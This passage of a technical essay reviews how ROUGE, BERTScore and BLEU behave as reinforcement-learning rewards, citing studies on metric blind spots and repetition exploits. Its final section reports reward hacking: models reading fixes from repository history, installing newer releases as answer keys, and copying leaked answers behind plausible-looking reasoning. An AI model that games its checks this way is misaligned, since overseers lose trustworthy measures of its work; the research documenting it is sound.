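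Embedding-based metrics can also miss an added "not". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews an experiment in which BERT had to fill in something's category. BERT gave the correct category, then gave the same answer after researchers inserted "not", which made the sentence false. In another experiment, Leung and colleagues applied BERTScore and a related metric to 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences, and the similarity scores stayed high. In broader tests, such metrics gave lower scores to sentences damaged in other ways but still scored negated sentences relatively well. Further training may fix this weakness, since BERT completed the negated sentences correctly after being trained on a negation task.

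BERTScore's optional weighting doesn't solve the problem. It multiplies each token's contribution by the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain the token. With natural logarithms, a word found in one reference text out of ten gets a weight of 2.3, and a word found in one out of a thousand gets 6.9. This would make "rejected" count more than "the", which helps with the false court sentence. But "not" is a common word, so the weighting would make the negated sentence even harder to detect.

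BERTScore can also miss errors in numbers and pronouns. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for edits that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. The successful edits often changed a number, a date or a time, or replaced "he" with "she" or "it". In four of the examples, BERTScore rose slightly, by between 0.17% and 0.52%, while several other metrics fell sharply. General rules based on such edits worked against BERTScore on only some texts, so a policy couldn't rely on them everywhere. In training, the more likely harm is that the reward does too little to correct these errors. If changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" barely affects the score, few updates will favour the right day.

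### Several tokens matching one

Because BERTScore has no equivalent of ROUGE's clipping, a policy may be able to gain from padding and repetition. Suppose that an output has $L$ tokens and a precision of $P$, and that the policy adds a token whose best similarity is $s$. If the other vectors stay the same, the new precision is higher when

$$\frac{LP+s}{L+1}>P,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>P$$

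Adding a token to the output raises BERTScore's precision if the token matches the reference better than the output's average token does. Recall can't fall, so the F1 score rises too. The added token may match a reference word that the output has already covered.

The earlier toy case, with its invented similarities, shows the effect. The reference text was "Appeal rejected" and the output was "Judges rejected challenge". The table adds a second "rejected" and compares greedy matching with one-to-one matching, which allows each token only one partner and picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

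| Output | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore, greedy | BERTScore, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges rejected challenge | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Judges rejected rejected challenge | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Only the greedy version rewards the repetition. The calculation assumes that the second "rejected" has the same vector as the first. In a real network, the second vector would differ because the word's context is different, and it would probably match less well. Context therefore gives BERTScore some protection against repetition, but how much depends on the network and the sentence.

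### A narrow range of scores

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest spreading them out by replacing each score $F$ with $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score for random sentence pairs. If $b$ is 0.8, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.92 become 0.50 and 0.60, and their order stays the same.

When BERTScore is the only reward, rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because normalising within the group cancels both the shift and the stretch. The narrow range therefore doesn't weaken the training signal in GRPO, although a trivial difference in wording can still produce a full-sized update, as it can with ROUGE. In an algorithm that uses unnormalised scores, the same rescaling makes the reward five times as strong relative to the KL penalty.

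### Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore

BERTScore had good evidence behind it as a way to compare finished systems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven sets of systems that translated into English. In six of them, the systems' average BERTScores tracked human ratings more closely than BLEU did. For German, the correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore and 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish, with only five systems, BERTScore did worse, at 0.499 against BLEU's 0.657. Like Lin's evidence for ROUGE, these are correlations between averages.

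Li, Lei and colleagues tried BERTScore as a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a small summariser by likelihood, then continued training with several objectives, using unweighted BERTScore F1 in place of ROUGE-L. The table gives their results on CNN/Daily Mail. Its last two columns show what share of the summaries' five-word sequences were repeats and what share did not occur in the article.

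| Objective | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated | Not in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 62.77 | 29.46 | | |
| ROUGE only | 60.11 | 33.89 | | |
| ROUGE and likelihood | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.8% | 21.3% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| BERTScore only | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.0% | 41.4% |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE but lowered BERTScore, whereas training on BERTScore alone raised both. BERTScore training also produced the least repetition and the most wording that was the model's own, even though an exact copy of the reference would get the maximum BERTScore.

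Crowd workers then compared summaries on a sample of 500 items, seeing the article but not the reference text. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the BERTScore-only summary more fluent than the one from the mixture of ROUGE and likelihood in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%. They found it more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%. The BERTScore-only model also won both comparisons on Gigaword, a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Its sentences evidently stayed readable without a likelihood term, unlike those of the ROUGE-only policy of Paulus and colleagues.

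The comparison makes BERTScore look somewhat better than it is. Paulus and colleagues had blocked repetition when their model generated summaries, but Li and colleagues left this out to see what each reward did by itself. Their baseline therefore repeated two thirds of its five-word sequences and was not very hard to beat on fluency. BERTScore also didn't always reduce repetition. On Gigaword, 20.2% of words were repeats when training combined BERTScore with likelihood, compared with 11.6% for the ROUGE mixture and 7.2% for BERTScore alone. The workers judged only relevance and fluency, so the experiment can't show whether the policy became more or less accurate about negations, numbers and names.

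One published example suggests that BERTScore can misjudge simple cases. The reference text was "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". A summary that began with "eu" instead of "european" but otherwise matched the reference scored 96.63. Repeating the last word, "euro euro", lowered the score to 95.05. But a summary that ended "vote yes to adopting euro", which is grammatical and agrees with the article, scored 90.38. If the last two summaries had been the outputs in a GRPO group, training would have reinforced the repetition.

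### One-to-one matching as a reward

Jin and Gildea's *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation* (2022) tested whether greedy matching matters in training. They describe earlier problems with similarity rewards in machine translation. One system used a separately trained sentence-similarity score and needed a length penalty to limit repetitive outputs. Another optimised BERTScore directly by differentiation and overfitted after a few epochs (passes through the training data), with BERTScore rising while BLEU fell. Jin and Gildea suggest that Li and colleagues may have avoided such problems partly because BERT's embeddings suit news text.

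Their own task was to turn an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who does what to whom, into an English sentence. They trained T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, on about 36,000 pairs. Each reward had a weight of 0.3, and likelihood had a weight of 0.7. One reward replaced greedy matching with the best one-to-one matching, which a program can find quickly by solving a standard assignment problem. Another allowed partial matches, dividing each token's weight among several tokens to minimize the total weighted distance. BLEURT, in the last column, is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

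| Training | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| BLEU reward | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| Greedy BERTScore reward | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| Partial matching reward | 36.91 | 55.96 |
| One-to-one matching reward | 37.65 | 57.01 |

With the greedy reward, the model scored worse than with likelihood training alone on these two metrics and on two others that Jin and Gildea report. One-to-one matching gave the best result on all four, and beat the BLEU reward even on BLEU. The model trained with it also kept improving on the validation data long after the likelihood-only model began to overfit at epoch 18.

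This is good evidence that the matching rule can change what a policy learns, although according to Jin and Gildea, BERTScore's designers had found that the rule makes little difference to evaluation. Both findings can be right, because there is no particular reason to expect a system that wasn't trained on BERTScore to repeat the words that match best.

It is less clear that repetition explains the gap. In Jin and Gildea's example, the model trained with greedy matching uses "bacterium" twice and then "bacteriums", but the model trained with one-to-one matching also uses "bacterium" twice. They give no count of repetitions and no human ratings. They also took the vectors from the lowest level of T5 itself instead of from BERT. Those vectors contain little or no information about context, so a repeated word would match about as well as the original. This probably makes greedy matching easier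 to exploit than in standard BERTScore. One-to-one matching would not help with the court ruling, because "accepted" would still pair with "rejected".

### Tests from 2026

Current models seldom need a reward to teach them grammar, so it matters more whether embedding similarity rewards the right content. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that simulate an environment, such as a shopping website, for another AI system to act in. The simulator reads the history and the latest action, then writes the next page. The real page serves as the reference text. Huang and colleagues damaged 100 real observations in several ways and scored each result against the original. Their own metric, the behaviour score in the table, uses a frozen language model as the shopper or player and measures how much the damage changes the probability of the action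 that came next in the recorded session.

| Damage | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content removed | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0 | 0.763 |
| The needed object removed | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Content shuffled | 0.953 | 0.726 | 0 | 0.671 |
| Random noise | 0.666 | 0.297 | 0 | 0.174 |

Removing the object that the next action requires makes the page useless, yet BERTScore and ROUGE-L both rate this as the mildest damage in the table. The object takes up far fewer words than the irrelevant content. Exact match gives every page zero, so it can't rank them. GPT-4o made the same mistake as the similarity scores when it compared the texts without being given the next action, scoring 0.466 with irrelevant content removed and 0.824 with the object removed. A better grasp of language may therefore not be enough if the scorer isn't given the text's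 purpose.

These are scores for fixed texts. Huang and colleagues trained simulators using GRPO with word-overlap F1 and with exact match as rewards, but never with BERTScore. They then took the shopping tasks an agent could solve on the real site and measured how many it still solved when it planned its actions in the simulator. For one small agent, the share was 34.5% before reinforcement learning, 31.0% after training on word overlap, 34.5% after exact match and 48.3% after training on the behaviour score. The agent could solve only 29 of the 200 tasks on the real site, so the drop with word overlap is one task, and each configuration had only one training run. Across the 16 combinations of environment, simulator and agent, the behaviour reward beat word overlap in 13 and tied in three. That supports rewarding what a text enables someone to do, but it isn't direct evidence about BERTScore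 as a reward.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained on BERTScore. Their model receives a single vector from inside a language model that has just read a short text, and tries to reproduce that text, which serves as the reference text. For each vector, they sampled eight attempts and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring one, subject to some filters. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring attempt in each pair more probable relative to the other and uses the frozen starting model as its reference model.

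They compared BERTScore with two rewards for content, one based on a question about the gist of the text and the other on a question about a detail. For both, another language model, Qwen3-32B, answered the question using only the reconstructed text, then graded its answer against the original. The BERTScore and gist runs used the same number of pairs, and all the scores below come from 1,560 held-out texts.

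| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged. The slight falls in the other two columns are probably noise, because the gains varied with a standard deviation of about 0.01 when Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds. The content rewards had much larger effects, raising both judged scores while BERTScore fell. A developer who chose between these models by BERTScore would therefore have rejected the better ones. An outdated network can't explain this, because the team computed BERTScore with a version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had further training in recognising when one sentence contradicts another.

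Qwen3-32B both supplied the content rewards and judged the results, which may exaggerate those gains, although its grades correlated at 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The bigger limitation is that DPO trained on a fixed set of attempts by the starting model. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps sampling and can build on small successes, so it might have raised BERTScore, either by improving its outputs or by exploiting the metric. The experiment shows that BERTScore was a poor guide for choosing among these attempts, but not what a policy would do if it were trained online to maximize the score. The result also does not hold for every task, since BERTScore rewards have matched BLEU rewards in instruction following.

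*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses BERTScore as a reward in online GRPO. The model watches a film clip and speaks as one of the characters. BERTScore compares its line with the reference line, and three other rewards cover the output format, the scene description and the usefulness of the reasoning. The team normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, so BERTScore's narrow range makes no difference. With the team's chosen weights, the average grade from a GPT-5-mini judge rose from 69.79 before reinforcement learning to 73.13 after it.

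Wang, Shi and colleagues then raised BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, leaving the other weights at 1.0. The grade for use of visual evidence fell from 74.1 to 71.39, and the grade for staying in character as the scene changed fell from 70.54 to 67.29. The average was 70.26, so little of the gain from reinforcement learning remained. They attribute this to too much emphasis on surface similarity to the expected line. They may be right, but BERTScore's share of the total weight rose only from 25% to 29%, and without repeated runs the drop could also be ordinary variation between training runs. They did not train a version without BERTScore, so its contribution to the original improvement is unknown.

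## When rewards based on a reference text do work

The best evidence that an overlap score can serve as a reward comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They trained language models to follow general instructions, with no reward except word overlap with a reference text, and the results came close to those of a reward model trained on human preferences. The overlap score was BLEU, the machine translation metric. It takes the precision of single words and of runs of two, three and four words, combines the four figures in a geometric mean, and multiplies the result by a penalty for short outputs:

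$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\!\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped share of the output's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference text, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference text. Precision alone would favour an output of a few words that are likely to match, and the brevity penalty BP prevents that. When there are several reference texts, BLEU counts matches with any of them, so an output can get credit for combining phrases from different references. Lin's rule for ROUGE doesn't allow this.

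BLEU does no better than ROUGE on the court ruling. The false sentence, "The court accepted the appeal on Monday," has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU of 0.49. The fair paraphrase shares no pair of words with the editor's sentence, so its BLEU is zero. Chang and colleagues smooth the score so that one missing match doesn't reduce it to zero, but the false sentence still scores higher. If BLEU works as a reward, the reason is probably the prompts, the reference texts or the models, since the formula has the same flaw as ROUGE's.

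### Agreement with human preferences

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked BLEU against 889 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. They left out ties, had other language models write reference texts, and counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
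|---|---|
| BLEU, reference text by Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference text by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five reference texts | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

With 889 choices, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU's lead of nine points over the length rule is real. The paper also tests a reward model with 27 billion parameters but gives its agreement as 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it.

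Gemini was much stronger than some of the other models, but its reference texts were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, agreement fell as the difference in length grew (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched phrases in a long reference text obscure the difference between two answers. With one Claude reference text, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU, so the result doesn't depend on BLEU's formula.

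One example shows how counting shared words can detect a factual error. The task was to give the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the higher BLEU shared the language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference text, while the other answer gave a wrong figure. A good reference text contains the correct number, so an answer that gets it wrong loses those matches. Agreement was poor in mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can be written quite differently.

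The 74.2% figure probably overstates how well BLEU ranks outputs during training. Chatbot Arena compares responses from two different models, one of which may answer the wrong question. GRPO requires ranking several outputs of the same policy, which is harder. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that ROUGE agreed with human preferences only about 57% of the time when the outputs came from the same model, though it tested summaries rather than general instructions.

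### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from an existing training set with one reference text for each prompt. People wrote 45% of the reference texts, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Before training, the team ran each model on all the prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over those prompts, sampling eight answers to each.

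They compared BLEU with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with ordinary imitation of the reference texts. As a control, they also used a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward, because other researchers had found that random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

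| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points, nearly nine tenths of the gain from the reward model. The random reward added only one point, so GRPO by itself doesn't explain the gain. On the smaller Qwen model, BLEU achieved about 60% of the reward model's improvement. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, although neither helped much. The Llama model had needed imitation training on the 50,000 prompts before it could handle chat-style instructions.

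BLEU does less well when compared with imitation. When Chang and colleagues ran imitation for the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Both methods used the same reference texts, so anyone able to train on BLEU could have imitated those texts instead, usually with an equal or better benchmark score. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison is strictly fair, because a step of GRPO and a step of imitation do different things. But their results are better evidence that BLEU is a usable reward than that it is the best use of a set of reference texts.

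BLEU's clearest practical advantages over a reward model are that it needs no preference data and its speed. The faster of two BLEU programs scored an answer up to 48 times faster than the reward model did.

The paper lists the learning rate, group size and length limits but no weight for a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether training included one. The team used Hugging Face's training library, TRL, whose default weight has changed. A forum reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* gives the default as 0.04, whereas Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now gives it as zero and describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. The results therefore don't show that the penalty helped or that BLEU is safe without one.

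### Prompts, reference texts and metrics

Chang and colleagues varied several parts of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 prompts instead of 5,000. The choice of prompts made the largest difference. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest starting BLEU raised the average from 34.3 to 45.3. Random prompts gave 40.7, prompts of medium difficulty 38.8, and the easiest 33.4, which is slightly below the starting model, although the paper describes an improvement in every setup.

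This pattern fits what BLEU can and can't detect. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model answered a request for newspaper headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, including a fragment of Korean. Any attempt at the headlines would have shared more words with the reference text. On easy prompts, where all eight answers already resemble the reference text, the remaining differences in BLEU probably more often reflect wording, and GRPO's normalisation can amplify them. This explanation is untested because the team didn't compare the answers within groups.

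The source of the reference texts mattered too. The original ones, part human and part machine, did best:

| Reference texts for the BLEU reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original training set | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt (the original and four models') | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

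The reward model reached 44.1 on the same 1,000 prompts. Using five reference texts worked better than using any one model's texts alone, but no better than using the original single references. Gemini's texts almost eliminated the gain and left two of the four benchmark scores below the starting model's. They averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512. Against a typical Gemini text, the brevity penalty would multiply the score of even the longest possible output by about 0.73, and the policy could never imitate all of the text. Length is the most likely cause of the poor result, but Gemini's texts may have differed in other ways, and the team did not train on shortened versions.

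Chang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.34, which they call moderately strong, between how well each model's reference texts agreed with users and how well the trained policy performed. With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Llama's texts worked nearly as well as Claude's, even though Llama is a much weaker model, so the reference writer may only need to write better than the policy.

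Changing the metric had less effect than changing the prompts. A BERTScore reward with five reference texts reached 44.2, the same as BLEU with five, and the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached 41.6. Adding BLEU to the reward model's score gave 43.9, no better than either reward alone. The combination had matched users' judgments on a fixed set of answers more often than either one, but better agreement again did not produce a better policy. Making the model write out its reasoning before each answer lowered the average to 38.6.

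### The trained model's answers

Automatically graded benchmark scores can hide the padding and repetition that earlier overlap rewards produced, so Chang and colleagues also examined the answers. The 7B policy trained on BLEU averaged 686 tokens per answer, with 15.5% of its phrases repeated. The policy trained on the reward model averaged 554 tokens and 13.2% repetition, while the imitation-trained model averaged 947 tokens and 20.1%. BLEU training therefore didn't produce excessively long answers or the broken fragments that Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE in 2017.

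The 7B policy trained with BLEU began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B policy 52%, even though the word appears in fewer than 1% of the reference texts. The policies trained on the reward model picked up "Sure!" instead. Since BLEU gave almost no direct reward for "Certainly!", Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency Qwen already had. If so, a phrase can become common during training even if the reward doesn't favour it.

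The team checked accuracy with VeriScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for support for each in web search results. On three sets of questions, the share of supported claims was highest for the BLEU policy:

| Questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (questions about current facts) | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
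| AskHistorians (history questions) | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

This is surprising for a score that can't distinguish "accepted" from "rejected" in a single sentence. Rewarding similarity to reference texts full of correct names and dates may have favored correct answers on average, as in the population example. However, VeriScore measures how many claims have support, not whether the question was answered correctly. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU policy named Kane Tanaka and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected that claim but accepted that she "is the world's oldest verified living person". It also accepted that she had lived through both world wars, and listed some of these claims twice. A policy could raise its share of supported claims by adding obvious remarks like these, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of greater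 accuracy.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared the BLEU policy's answers with the reward-model policy's on 120 prompts, without knowing which policy had written which. Openers such as "Certainly!" that would have given it away were removed. One judge rated the BLEU answer better or equal in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. The second judge preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5%, so BLEU may have won outright less often than it lost. The judges agreed only moderately when both had a preference. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that there was an obvious collapse in quality not reflected in the benchmark scores.

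### Weaker results from a similar experiment

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, from the same year and university, was much less favourable to overlap rewards. Yapei Chang is an author of both papers. The study mainly tested PrefBERT, a small network of 150 million parameters that reads the reference text and the output together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. The researchers trained PrefBERT on 19,000 rated answers and compared it as a reward with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model that doesn't use a reference text.

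They trained two Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with a KL penalty and four outputs per group. The roughly 29,500 training prompts were Reddit questions, general instructions and requests for longer documents. GPT-4 rated answers to about 3,300 test prompts, and four of the authors rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people | Words per answer (3B) |
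|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Imitation in place of reinforcement learning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, and the smaller one much lower. Human raters put the 3B versions slightly above the starting model, but the difference is too small to rely on. The human ratings also contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). At best, ROUGE-L and BERTScore helped very little. ROUGE-L also nearly doubled the share of repeated word pairs, from 4.7% to 8.6%, while BERTScore left it unchanged.

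During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. The researchers suggest that the signal was too weak to teach the model anything specific. This explanation is plausible for ROUGE-L but fits BERTScore less well, because the policy did learn to raise BERTScore and GPT-4's rating of the answers still fell.

The reward model's result affects how far the automatic grades in both papers can be trusted. Within 60 steps, the policy trained on the reward model was writing answers of the maximum permitted length. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as the PrefBERT policy's, but people rated them well below the starting model's. If the automatic grader in the other experiment also favoured longer answers, it may have raised the score of the BLEU policy, whose answers were about a quarter longer than those of the policy it was compared with. The human comparison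 in that experiment is some evidence against this, as is the result for the 3B model, where the BLEU policy wrote longer answers and still scored lower.

### Overlap rewards in speech and long-form writing

Overlap rewards are still used for tasks with short, fairly predictable answers. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) uses BLEU as the reward for training a model that translates speech or answers questions about it. For question answering, the researchers trained the model separately with BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of the others, and BLEU gave the highest average. These metrics all compare the output with a reference text, so the experiment shows which reward was the best compromise among them, but not whether listeners would have preferred the answers.

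They also tried adding the reference text to the group of sampled outputs, so that GRPO could reinforce it directly. This improved BLEU on translation but made question answering worse. They suggest this may be because the model had already been trained on translation but not on question answering, and training on text it hadn't produced itself was less stable where it had more to learn.

Researchers now tend to use other rewards for long answers. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form writing, compares its method with rewards from language-model judges that give single scores, score against a rubric or choose between pairs of outputs. It doesn't use an overlap score, even as a baseline. One paper's baselines are weak evidence about a whole field, but they fit the growing use of judges that can assess an answer without matching its wording to another text.

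### Explanations that remain conjecture

The BLEU experiments tested the choice of prompts directly and the choice of reference texts in part. Several other differences might explain why BLEU worked when earlier overlap rewards failed, but no experiment has isolated them.

The most plausible explanation is that the reference texts were better than what the policy could already write. Training a model to imitate the reference texts is a rough check of this, because it also pulls outputs towards them. In the BLEU experiment, imitation raised every model's score. In the PrefBERT experiment, it lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3B model from 3.59 to 2.59, which the researchers partly blame on casual and sometimes inaccurate Reddit answers.

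The starting models differed accordingly. Chang and colleagues, who trained on BLEU, deliberately started with versions of Qwen without the developer's instruction training, while the PrefBERT team started with versions that had it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the PrefBERT team's starting models, scored 39.6 on Chang and colleagues' benchmarks. The plain 3B model reached only 33.8 after training on BLEU, so even the improved model was worse than the one ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed to improve. Separating this explanation from the others would require training the instruction-tuned model on BLEU with reference texts that are clearly better than its own answers.

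Chang and colleagues credit their results to stronger language models, good machine-written reference texts and better training algorithms. Stronger models very likely explain the absence of sentence fragments, but they explain the better content less well, because the PrefBERT team's models were also fluent and the one with 1.5 billion parameters still got much worse. The same rewards harmed the 3B model less, which suggests that capability offers some protection, though two sizes from one family can't establish a trend.

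The BLEU training was also short, a single pass over 5,000 prompts. Overlap scores fail most clearly under strong optimisation. For example, human preference for ROUGE-selected summaries fell once the selection became strict. The BLEU results contain a slight hint of this. Going from 1,000 prompts to 5,000 raised the reward model's average from 44.1 to 45.9 but lowered BLEU's from 45.3 to 44.6. Differences of that size may be noise, and the extra prompts were also easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more training. A longer run would show whether BLEU stops being useful once the policy has learned to answer the question at all.

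Finally, most of the prompts asked for new writing, so they probably contained little text the policy could copy to raise its BLEU score, whereas a summariser has a whole article in its prompt. Chang and colleagues measured length, repetition, refusals and formatting in their policies' answers, but not copying. Their result may not carry over to tasks where the source and reference texts share many words.

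## What a model copies, and when copying raises its score

A policy that summarises news articles can always copy from the article in its prompt. How much this raises its score depends on how the editor wrote the reference text. If the editor lifted a sentence from the article, a policy that lifts the same sentence can get a perfect score, but if the editor rewrote everything, copying scores much lower. Researchers also use "copying" for two other behaviours, in which the policy reproduces the reference text itself, either because the text leaked into its input or because it memorised the text in earlier training. The three behaviours need different kinds of access, and not all of them carry over to new prompts.

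### Sources, leaks and memory

A policy needs only the prompt to copy from the source text, so one that has learned to copy sentences from one article can do the same with articles in new prompts. The copying may receive less reward where editors rewrite more of the source.

Training normally uses the reference text only to compute the score, as in the formulas of Paulus and colleagues. The policy can copy the reference only if that text appears in its input, such as in the prompt, a retrieved passage or a tool's output.

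Such leaks are common where models learn by using tools. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes faults in a large collection of training environments, meaning tasks packaged with their tools and scoring programs. The most common was reference leakage, with 60 environments returning the reference to the model in some form. The reference most often appeared in feedback on a failed attempt, a tool result with hidden metadata still attached, or an error message meant to help the model retry.

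The best-documented leaks are in software repair. In the usual setup, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, the model receives a program as it stood before a known bug was fixed, and the reward comes from hidden tests that pass only after the fix. If the developers prepare the program carelessly, its stored history still contains the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a model that displayed the published fix with a single command and another that copied a missing function from a leftover build folder. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), some models installed a newer release of the program and used it as an answer key.

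Reference summaries could leak in a similar way. For example, a search tool that fetched the original web page of a CNN/Daily Mail article would also return the highlights used as its reference summary.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to copy this number and failed when the team removed it or replaced it with a wrong one. The model's written reasoning often looked like a real attempt to solve the problem. In one case, it worked towards a wrong result and then switched to the leaked answer at the end. Replacing the leaked answer is therefore a better test for copying than reading the explanation.

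A model that has learned to look for leaked answers may keep looking after a particular leak is closed. In one environment described in *Avalon-M1*, the developers had inserted a bug as an unsaved change to a repository, so one command displayed the bug and another restored the original code. When the developers closed routes like this, the model often found another.

A policy can recite a memorised reference text without a leak at the time of writing, but it must have been exposed to the text earlier. The text may have been in the web pages used for the model's first training, or the policy may have learned it by imitation, since developers often train on the reference texts before starting reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning alone gives the policy only one number per output, so it is a slow way to learn a particular text. Memorised texts help only with the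 prompts they belong to, but stock phrases that recur across reference texts can also help with new prompts.

There is little direct evidence of memorised answers in reward training. *Avalon-M1* reports that the model won 61.8% of its bets in a cricket betting environment, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market. It describes this as consistent with hindsight from pre-training, but better forecasting would produce the same gap. Testing the model on matches played after its training data ended would separate the two explanations, because only forecasting skill would still help.

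| What the policy copies | What it needs | On new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The prompt | Carries over wherever there is a source text |
| Leaked reference text | The reference text in the prompt, a retrieved passage or a tool's output | Works only where the leak remains |
| Memorised reference text | Earlier training on that reference text | Works only for prompts whose reference text it has memorised |

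### The reward for copying a leaked reference text

An exact copy of the reference text has a ROUGE score of 1, because every word and word sequence matches. It also has the maximum BERTScore, because each token has an identical partner in an identical context. The copy therefore maximizes any weighted sum of the two scores. Adding BERTScore to ROUGE doesn't discourage this copying, because a second score helps only if outputs that exploit the first do badly on the second.

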